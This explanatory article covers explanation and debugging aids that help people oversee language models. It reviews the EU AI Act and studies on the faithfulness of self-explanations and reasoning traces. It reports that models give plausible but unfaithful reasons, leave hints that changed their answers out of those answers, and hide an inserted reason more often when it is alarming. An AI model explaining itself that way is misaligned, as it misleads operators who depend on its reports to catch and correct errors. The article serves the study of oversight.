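# Explanation and troubleshooting tools in language model interfaces as aids to human oversight

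## What must an operator know to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by a person who can change what the system does or undo its effects. Makers of AI products try to support that person with explanation and troubleshooting tools, such as written reasons for an output, records of the steps a system took, warnings about uncertainty, and software for finding faults. Lawmakers also count on such tools, for example in the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to judge how well these tools work when the system is a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The model calculates its output using a vast array of numbers that have no readable labels. If someone asks the model for a reason, the reason it gives is also generated text.

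### One wrong refund

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message, looks up the order, fetches the returns policy, and then issues or refuses the refund. It is an agent in the now usual sense, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its tools here are an order database and a payment system. A shop employee is its operator, the person who supervises a running AI system and can accept, correct or stop what it does.

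The operator sees that the assistant has refunded 180 euros for a coffee machine delivered 45 days earlier, although the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. To detect this error, she needed the delivery date, the return policy and a habit of checking, but no explanation from the assistant. If she had let the refund stand because the assistant is usually right, that would have been overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong.

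Diagnosis means working out that something went wrong, where, and why, so it starts with detection. The assistant's stated reason is that the machine was faulty and the request fell within the return period. The second claim is false, but it does not show how the mistake arose. The assistant may have fetched last winter's holiday policy, which allowed 60 days, or counted from the wrong date. Or the customer may have written "your colleague already agreed to this", and that changed the decision. Identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-step task to fail is called failure attribution.

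To find which candidate was the cause, she reruns the request with one thing changed each time. An input altered to test what the output depended on is called a counterfactual. The assistant still pays when she removes the sentence about the colleague, but refuses when she replaces the holiday policy with the current one. She repeats each run several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The pattern holds, so the old holiday policy was the cause.

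Prognosis is the separate ability to predict what the system will do on inputs or in situations not yet seen. Diagnosis helps with this because different causes of the same visible error can lead to different future errors. If the holiday policy is at fault, the assistant will wrongly pay requests from day 31 to day 60 and refuse one from day 70. If the customer's sentence had been at fault, the assistant might also have paid a request from day 70 that contained the same sentence. Even with a diagnosis, the operator still does not know whether the assistant fetches the old policy every time or only for orders marked as gifts. She might also be able to predict errors without a diagnosis, if a tally of past mistakes showed that most of them involved gifts.

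Her next step depends on whether the error will recur. If it was a single slip, she can reverse the payment and move on. If it will happen forty times a day, she has to delete the old policy, hold every late request for her own review, or switch the assistant off until someone has repaired it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The refund story assumes that the operator can act on what she learns. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four requirements a person must meet to do this reliably, including the ability to act.

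- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer has none. Neither does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a complaint form that nobody reads.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to choose well. That covers what the system is doing, the risks, the available interventions and their likely results. The knowledge may have gaps, so long as it suffices for the task.
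- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the interests of everyone concerned. Someone who oversees university admissions and overrides good results for applicants of a disliked group has all the other conditions and still makes matters worse.

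On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button within arm's reach, while a committee using a tool that ranks applications may only need to be able to disregard the ranking.

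Explanation tools support epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. They count explanations, what-if analyses and log files as part of what makes a system understandable, and they say that understandable systems contribute only to that one condition. Even a perfect diagnosis on the refund operator's screen doesn't help if the payment has already cleared and she cannot recall it. It helps little if her manager measures her by requests closed per hour, or if she must write a report each time she overrules the assistant and wants to avoid the extra work.

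Even epistemic access depends on much besides explanation. The same list names eleven factors that improve it, and seven of them concern the person or the workplace, including training, knowledge of the field, motivation, and time to form a view before seeing the machine's. Three other factors damage it: exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking and thinking. A system that works well most of the time encourages this bias. The list comes from argument and earlier literature, and its compilers say that parts of the mapping still need considerable empirical research. Whatever that research finds, a person who fully understands a system but has no power to act does not reduce risk.

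### What the EU AI Act requires

European law makes several of these conditions legal duties, but only for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy deployers can expect and the foreseeable circumstances that may change it. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs. "Where applicable", they must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

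Oversight itself is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must deliver the system in such a form that the people who oversee it can do the following, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the pull of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
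- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues compared a 2024 version of this list with their four conditions. Understanding and interpretation fall under epistemic access, while override and interruption require causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the list because the law regulates conduct, though its fines give people a reason to act as if they had such intentions. The comparison also showed that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. This gap matters for diagnosis. In the refund case, the fault was in the input, specifically the document the assistant had fetched.

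Neither article requires a system to give a reason for each output or sets a test for whether the reasons it does give are true. The duty to supply correct information applies to the instructions for use. The Act does slightly more to help operators predict a system's behaviour, because the information it requires includes expected accuracy and known limitations. But these describe average behaviour, and an operator usually wants to know how the system will handle the next case.

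The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the general application date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product law in Annex I, either as products or as safety components of products. A system already on the market by its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

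The European Union also allowed exceptions in substance. The Commission can limit how the articles apply to product-related systems where other product legislation protects people equally well, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The articles no longer apply directly to machinery; corresponding requirements are to come through the separate machinery regulation. Whether any of these duties would apply to a shop's refund assistant depends on how it is classified, so its operator may well have to rely on whatever tools the shop chose to buy.

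### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Long before language models existed, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, asked what an operator needs to know. Their central concept is situation awareness. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley repeats her 1988 definition, which has three levels. Perception is noticing relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is foreseeing their state in the near future. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, illustrates perception with a pilot who reads altitude and heading, or a plant operator who watches temperatures on a panel. In comprehension, the operator combines such cues into a picture of what is happening, and in projection, the operator predicts what will happen if nobody acts.

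Situation awareness became an established concept because of its role in accidents. Endsley cites a review of 175 military aviation mishaps in which poor situation awareness was the leading causal factor. In a second review, of major airline accidents between 1989 and 1992, it was a major factor in 88% of those that involved human error. Investigators reach such findings knowing how the flight ended, so the figures do not measure how many crashes a better display would have prevented.

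Comprehension corresponds to diagnosis and projection to prognosis. On the standard account, each level depends on those beneath it, and the failures at each level carry over quite directly to AI systems. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* gives Endsley's list of these failures. Perception can fail because the data are missing or hard to see, or because nobody looks at them. Comprehension can fail because the operator has no mental model of the system, has a wrong one, or relies too heavily on default values. Projection can fail because the operator extends current trends too far. The refund operator who predicts from a tally of gift orders, without knowing the mechanism, runs this risk because her forecast holds only until somebody edits the policy folder.

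More information alone does not fix these failures. Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can take in and interpret. A long explanation therefore draws attention away from everything else on the screen.

A group at the US Army Research Laboratory used these three levels to derive a model of what a machine should display. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the model, which shares the report's name. According to *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Level 1 shows the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning process, and Level 3 its projection of future outcomes. The developers tested the model with operators in simulation experiments on two systems, the Autonomous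 Squad Member and IMPACT.

Two cautions apply when a designer applies this scheme to language models. First, the agent's projection of outcomes is narrower than prognosis in the sense used here. A refund assistant may correctly forecast that the customer will receive 180 euros on Thursday, but the operator still won't know what it will do with tomorrow's requests. Second, a planning program that chooses a route by adding up explicit costs can display those costs, but a language model has no such list. Its "reasoning" display shows text that the model wrote, which may or may not match the computation in any given case.

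### The aids an interface can offer

Language model interfaces now offer six main kinds of aid. They differ in the information they draw on, and this difference matters more than how they look on the screen.

| Aid | What it consists of | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | The model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an output | Why this output? |
| Reasoning trace, or chain of thought | The step-by-step text a model writes before its answer | By what steps did the model reach the answer, and is one of them wrong? |
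| Action trace | The record of what an agent did: plans, tool calls, pages visited, screenshots and summaries | What did the agent do, in what order, with which data? |
| Stated uncertainty | A figure or a hedge in words, from the model's text or from the probabilities it assigns to possible words | Does this output need a check? |
| Debugging tool | Stored runs, with software to search them, edit an input and run a step again | Which step caused the failure, and what change would have prevented it? |
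| Activation reader | The model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text, and a second program that turns them into labels or sentences | What information was at work inside the model that its text may not show? |

Ordinary software can log each tool call in an action trace as it happens, so an entry showing that the assistant opened the holiday policy does not depend on the model's account of itself. Summaries in the trace lack this advantage when a language model writes them, as is often the case. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can therefore influence it, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. However, the presence of a step in the trace does not prove that the answer depended on it.

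Most of these aids are tools for diagnosis. Stated uncertainty is closer to a warning, because it directs the operator's attention without naming a cause. Any of these aids can help with prognosis if the cause it reveals also operates in other cases, which the operator has to establish separately.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) raises doubt about whether activation readers avoid the problem of self-report by starting from the computation instead of the model's prose. To make a network's internals legible, someone must compress them into a simpler stand-in built from features or concepts, and the person explaining them often supplies those concepts. People may then mistake the concepts for the model's own. Pafla and colleagues accept that such stand-ins can be valuable for analysis and debugging, but object to presenting them to users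 as explanations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An explanation can be both, but "the machine was faulty and the request fell within the return period" is plausible without being faithful. "The policy I fetched allows 60 days" would have been faithful and would have led the operator straight to the error.

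An example from Pafla and colleagues shows how a faithful explanation helps a user. In their imagined clinic, staff use a score to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal ECG, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, adds 1 point. A raised level of troponin, a protein that shows up in the blood when heart muscle is damaged, also adds 1. Age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with 2 points or more go on the fast track. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG and a troponin test still pending scores 1.5 and waits. When the test shows raised troponin, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient moves to the fast track. A doctor asks why, and the nurse answers "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated". Anyone can check this answer against the scoring rules. Those two items make 2 points without the patient's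 age, and if either were absent, the score would fall to 1.5.

The clinic then adds a language-model chat assistant, which recommends the fast track and gives a sensible-sounding rationale. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin value changed, and the assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons change with the data, but no fixed rule determines how a given change in the data would affect the recommendation.

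The clinic is a thought experiment, so it does not show how often real assistants behave like this. Its inventors do not conclude that simple formulas are good and language models bad. They want any system to have a persistent structure that users can inspect, alter and hold to account. An operator can recover part of that by running counterfactuals, as in the refund case, but this takes many runs and shows her only the effects of the changes she thought to try.

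Developers often judge explanations by asking users whether they like them, but users' approval is weak evidence that the explanations help. A user rates an explanation on its wording, its tone and its fit with what she already believes, because she can't see what determined the output. The risk is greatest when the output is wrong, because a fluent explanation then gives her a reason to accept it. Pafla and colleagues point to a series of studies in which explanations persuaded people without helping them, and in some cases increased overreliance on incorrect outputs.

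Quality scores have a related weakness. A person or another language model grades an explanation for clarity and completeness, or for how closely it matches one that an expert wrote. An explanation can match the expert's even if the model reached its output another way. Even a faithful explanation with a high score may not help the operator if it is too long to read with hundreds of requests in the queue, or if it names a factor the operator cannot change.

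Better evidence comes from what people can do with an explanation. The usual measure for prognosis is simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output on a counterfactual input. For any tool, one can measure uplift, which is how much better the same person or program performs with the tool than without it. The shop could give two groups of operators the same mixture of sound and unsound refunds, show the assistant's reasons to only one group, and count the unsound refunds each group stops. It would also have to count the sound refunds each group blocks, because an explanation that made operators suspicious of everything would also lead them to stop more unsound ones.

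## Does a model's account of itself name what drove its output?

The operator can also use reruns, like those that traced the wrong refund to the old holiday policy, to test the assistant's stated reason without looking inside the model. The assistant wrote that it gave the refund because the coffee machine was faulty. If it still gives the refund when the operator deletes the mention of the fault from the customer's message, the refund did not depend on the fault, at least with everything else unchanged.

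That condition is needed because an output can have several causes, each sufficient alone. Suppose the assistant gives a refund whenever a machine is faulty, and also whenever the policy it fetched allows 60 days. When both are true, deleting the fault doesn't change the output, and neither does replacing the policy. To find out whether the fault alone would have led to the refund, the operator also needs to run the assistant with the fault kept and the other grounds removed.

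*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness using such interventions. A tester changes one factor in the prompt and collects a new decision and a new explanation. The explanation is faithful if it mentions the factor when the decision changed and omits it when the decision stayed the same. The tester doesn't have to know how the model computed either decision, but the test shows only how the output depends on the input, not the steps in between.

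### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY applied both kinds of run to explanations with ranked reasons. One of the study's two tasks is matching clients with financial advisors. The model reads descriptions of 13 advisors and a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals. It then picks an advisor and lists the three fields that most influenced the choice, in order of influence.

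A factor is necessary if changing it would change the output. Its necessity score, PN, is the share of trials in which that happens:

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^-} \sum_{t=1}^{n_f^-} \mathbb{I}\left[M\left(x_{-f}^{(t)}\right) \neq y\right]$$

M is the model, x is the original profile, and y = M(x) is the advisor the model first chose. The profile x₋f is the original with only factor f changed, to the most different valid value. For example, the lowest income bracket becomes the highest. 𝕀 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Each factor gets three trials, and n is the number that produced a valid answer.

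A factor is sufficient if it preserves the output when the other changeable information is gone. The sufficiency score, PS, is the share of trials in which the model repeats its original choice:

$$PS(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^+} \sum_{t=1}^{n_f^+} \mathbb{I}\left[M\left(x_{+f}^{(t)}\right) = y\right]$$

The profile x₊f keeps factor f and marks the other 17 fields as unknown. The list of advisors stays because the model has to choose from it.

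A hypothetical client is a 62-year-old bakery owner who has $900,000 to invest and wants to retire soon. The model recommends an advisor named Ortiz. It cites financial goals, age and investible assets, in that order, but not business ownership.

| Factor | Place in the explanation | Ortiz dropped when the factor changes | PN | Ortiz kept when only the factor remains | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
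| Financial goals | 1 | 3 of 3 trials | 1.00 | 2 of 3 trials | 0.67 |
| Age | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |
| Investible assets | 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Business ownership | not cited | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |

For financial goals, PN = (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 and PS = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Business ownership is fully necessary but not at all sufficient. Without the bakery, the client would no longer suit Ortiz, but several advisors serve business owners, so the bakery alone does not identify Ortiz as the match.

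The explanation ranks age above assets, although assets score higher on both measures. Pawar and colleagues compare the stated and measured orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here the correlation is 0.5, because two neighbouring factors out of three are swapped. The explanation also omits business ownership, which is more necessary than age.

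### What the models cited

The study used 100 synthetic client profiles and, for the second task, 100 synthetic prompts that a model rated for risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or social engineering. To measure a passage's necessity in this task, the researchers deleted it and counted any change in the rating, even of one point. Four of the eight listed models are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

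The instructions gave the models a fair chance by telling them to consider the two properties that the scores measure: whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome.

| Average over the eight models | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
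| Responses that left a more necessary factor uncited | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses that left a more sufficient factor uncited | 58.1% | 8.9% |

In the last two rows, "more" means that an uncited factor scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones. The correlations for advisor choice are lower than the 0.5 in the bakery example. Models varied widely. On prompt risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's order had almost no relation to necessity (0.014), while Gemini 3.5 Flash's order agreed fairly well with sufficiency (0.755).

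The 58% figure needs some care because a client profile leaves 15 fields uncited, whereas a risky prompt usually leaves one or none, so advisor explanations have far more chances to miss something. With three trials per factor, the highest of 15 uncited scores will also sometimes beat the lowest cited score by chance. Comparing whole sets gives a less dramatic result: the three cited fields had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three strongest uncited ones. Even so, an operator who reads the list may be missing fields that matter about as much as those on it.

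The lists did contain information about what drove the output. The field that a model cited first had an average necessity of 0.731, and across the 18 client fields, those cited more often tended to be more necessary (correlation 0.903). This fits with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which self-explanations helped a second model predict the first model's answers.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. In advisor choice, the share of responses that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In prompt risk, it fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily. In advisor choice, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then dropped to 0.353 at high effort. An operator who uses more reasoning may therefore get a better list of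 factors but still be unable to trust their order.

### Monitoring by cited factors

An operator with thousands of outputs will not rerun each one. She is more likely to count the factors cited in the explanations and treat the most frequent as the main drivers. This would have misled her in the prompt-risk task. When a prompt contained a jailbreak attempt (wording meant to make a model ignore its rules), the models cited it more often than any other risk. But harmful requests had the highest necessity and sufficiency, followed by requests for illegal advice.

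Suppose the risk ratings are too high. Relying on the counts, she rewrites the instructions about jailbreaks, but many of the ratings don't change because harmful requests were driving them. She may also expect a harmful request without jailbreak wording to get a low rating, and set her alerts accordingly. With the advisor tool, she might want to know whether marital status affects which advisor a person gets. If the explanations rarely mention it, she could wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

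Explanations can agree with each other without naming what drove the output. The four GPT-5.4 settings cited largely the same client fields, with an average overlap of 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their omission rates differed widely. If a model repeats its list of fields on every run, or a second model produces the same list, that shows only that the list is reproducible.

The scores depend on how large a change the tester makes. In a control experiment by Pawar and colleagues, the first-cited risky passage had a necessity score of 0.706 when it was replaced with a passage from a different category, and 0.311 when it was replaced with another wording of the same risk. An operator who runs such checks should therefore make changes of the size she expects in real requests. The published scores come from invented data that the bank has not released, so other teams cannot rerun the exact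 cases. The researchers advise treating an explanation used for monitoring or debugging as a set of claims to test.

### "I would have answered differently if ..."

Users can test another kind of self-explanation, the self-generated counterfactual explanation, by changing the input. For example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. The doctor can check this by entering 110 in a fresh session.

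Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such explanations for two properties. An explanation is valid if the proposed change flips the prediction, and minimal if no smaller change would. If 130 would have been enough, the answer "110" is valid but not minimal, and the doctor learns little from it about the model's threshold.

Checking whether a revision is minimal requires knowing where the model's prediction changes. The researchers built three small datasets, on personal income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for a few fields (between 1,600 and 1,936 cases). Seven models first gave a prediction for every case, which showed exactly where each model's prediction changed. Each model then had to revise the input in every case so that its own prediction would flip.

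The researchers measured distance by dividing the change in each field by that field's full range and averaging over the fields. Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors is worth less than $1.5 million, and the smallest change that flips this prediction is one more bedroom. Bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so one more is a quarter of that range, or 0.06 when averaged over the four fields. If the model instead proposes a house with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, the distance is 0.64. The proposal overshoots the smallest change by 0.58, which is called the excess distance. The proposed house is the largest in the dataset, and OpenAI's o3 proposed it in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the predicted price above the limit.

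Each model answered under two prompts. One simply asked for a revision that would flip the prediction, and the other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate distance. These are the results for o3:

| Dataset | Valid, any revision | Excess distance | Valid, smallest revision | Excess distance of the valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
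| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

All seven models showed this trade-off. When the prompt didn't ask for a small change, they proposed changes so large that the prediction was almost certain to flip. When it asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, they usually proposed one that was too small, so their statements about themselves were false. Averaged over models and datasets, they found an exact smallest change in 2.9% of cases under the first prompt and 14.9% under the second.

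Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed explanations in 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model and found no attempt to predict what the model itself would answer. The model discussed the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system. Explicit instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training does not reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in another session. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91.4% of the failed explanations still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic did not explain them either, because the reasoning models picked the nearest of four cases correctly at least 98% of the time.

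Larger models are better at part of this task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the older Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on film reviews and on sentence pairs whose relationship the model had to judge. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the model's own prediction. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between general ability and success, but they also required the edit to be the smallest one that would flip the prediction. To assess the size of an edit, Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how much of the original text survived, because nobody can list every possible film review to find the closest one that flips the prediction.

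When the model was asked to name the key evidence before making its edit, its edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that human readers had marked as decisive, but they flipped the prediction less often. A reviewer who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

### Planted hints

Testers can also supply the cause themselves by adding a hint to a question, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model chooses C without the hint and B with it, they know the hint changed the answer and can check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning (recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 study extended the method to reasoning models, which are trained to produce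 long traces before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. On three sets of school-level science questions, the model's answer with complete reasoning differed from its answer with none in fewer than 10% of cases. On algebra word problems, it differed in more than 60%. Without reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it relied on the written steps mainly for problems it could not reliably solve without them. Larger models relied on the steps less on most of the tasks studied.

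Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. It was 79.4% for hints about unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

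These percentages depend heavily on the measuring method. A second procedure, which looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to three judge models, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the main judge, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge produced it.

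Young also compared the trace with the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be that the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer leaves little room to explain the choice. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

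She could ask a follow-up question, but the reply may be no better. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into models' reasoning traces. For example, a model asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century normally names Einstein more than 99% of the time. The inserted sentence was that it should avoid Einstein, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). Across 50 such questions and three models, the expected item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of the lists.

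The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was extreme, Qwen3-8B gave it in 1.0% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. When it was plausible, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. In their other replies, the models tended to give unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the 30,000 follow-up questions covered every run with an inserted line, including those where the item had stayed on the list. The difference between extreme and plausible reasons is still a problem for oversight, because the models were less likely to reveal the inserted reason when it was more alarming.

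The evaluation organisation METR is more optimistic about traces. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that the usual hints are too simple, because a model can follow "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR made 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required a calculation or a puzzle to decode, and paired them with mathematics problems that the models could not solve. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the trace may have shown neither the decoding steps nor any mention of the clue. To get enough usable runs, METR had to write an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

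METR's result covers causes that take work to process. A customer's sentence such as "your colleague already agreed to this" doesn't require that work, so the refund assistant could act on it without mentioning it in its trace.

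## Do explanations let an observer predict what the model will do next?

An explanation can omit one of the causes of an answer and still help an observer predict the model's later answers. The simulatability test measures this benefit by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. Explanations usually improve the predictions when the observer is another language model. In a January 2026 study with human observers, explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate.

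### The test step by step

In one of the tasks in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models judged whether an employee would soon leave a company. A single round of the test runs like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. The employee is a woman aged 31 to 40 with a bachelor's degree, a low salary and an entry-level sales job, who joined the company within the past two years. GPT-5.2 predicts that she will leave and names her short time there as the strongest reason.
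2. The tester changes the question. The woman now has a postgraduate degree and has been with the company for three to five years.
3. An observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed one.
4. The observer also reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The tester puts the changed question to the model and checks both predictions. GPT-5.2 now answers that she will stay.

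Five observers read GPT-5.2's explanation in this case, and all five predicted the new answer correctly. The score doesn't depend on whether the real employee left, because the observer has to predict the model's answer, even if it is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates the reverse case. A model answers that dolphins swim and gives the explanation that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to say the same about starfish. If it says that starfish don't swim, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

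The prediction in step 3 is the baseline. It is needed because an observer can often guess correctly without an explanation, either by expecting the same answer again or by working out the answer herself and assuming the model will agree. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two rounds, which differ only in whether the observer sees the explanation, so any change in accuracy measures what the explanation adds.

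### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives the raw gain, but an observer who already predicts well has little room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the raw gain by the largest gain that was still possible. The result is the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

$$NSG = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

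A is the share of changed questions on which the observer correctly predicts the model's answer, measured with or without the explanation. Suppose an observer gets 80 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 86 right with them. Errors fall from 20 to 14, so NSG = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A rise from 50 to 56 correct predictions would give only 12%, because there were 50 errors to correct. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means no net benefit, and a negative value means observers did better without the explanations. Because NSG measures only the net change, the six extra correct predictions might reflect ten corrected errors and four new ones.

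The result also depends on how the tester changes the questions. If a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1, an observer can't predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. That question tests what the observer knows about the model's beliefs. Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The researchers avoided such cases by taking their changed questions from existing records. Six of the seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and in these the original and changed cases differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

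### Results for 18 models

The researchers drew 1,000 question pairs from each dataset and tested 18 models, using versions available in January 2026. Explanations improved the average predictions for every model. The raw gain was between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model explained | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong after reading it |
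|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but among the commercial models, larger ones did not give clearly better explanations. More reasoning effort helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user helped observers more than the full reasoning trace did, although the explanation averaged 135 words and the trace 722. An operator who wants to predict the model's next decision may therefore do better with the explanation than with the trace, at least on tasks like these.

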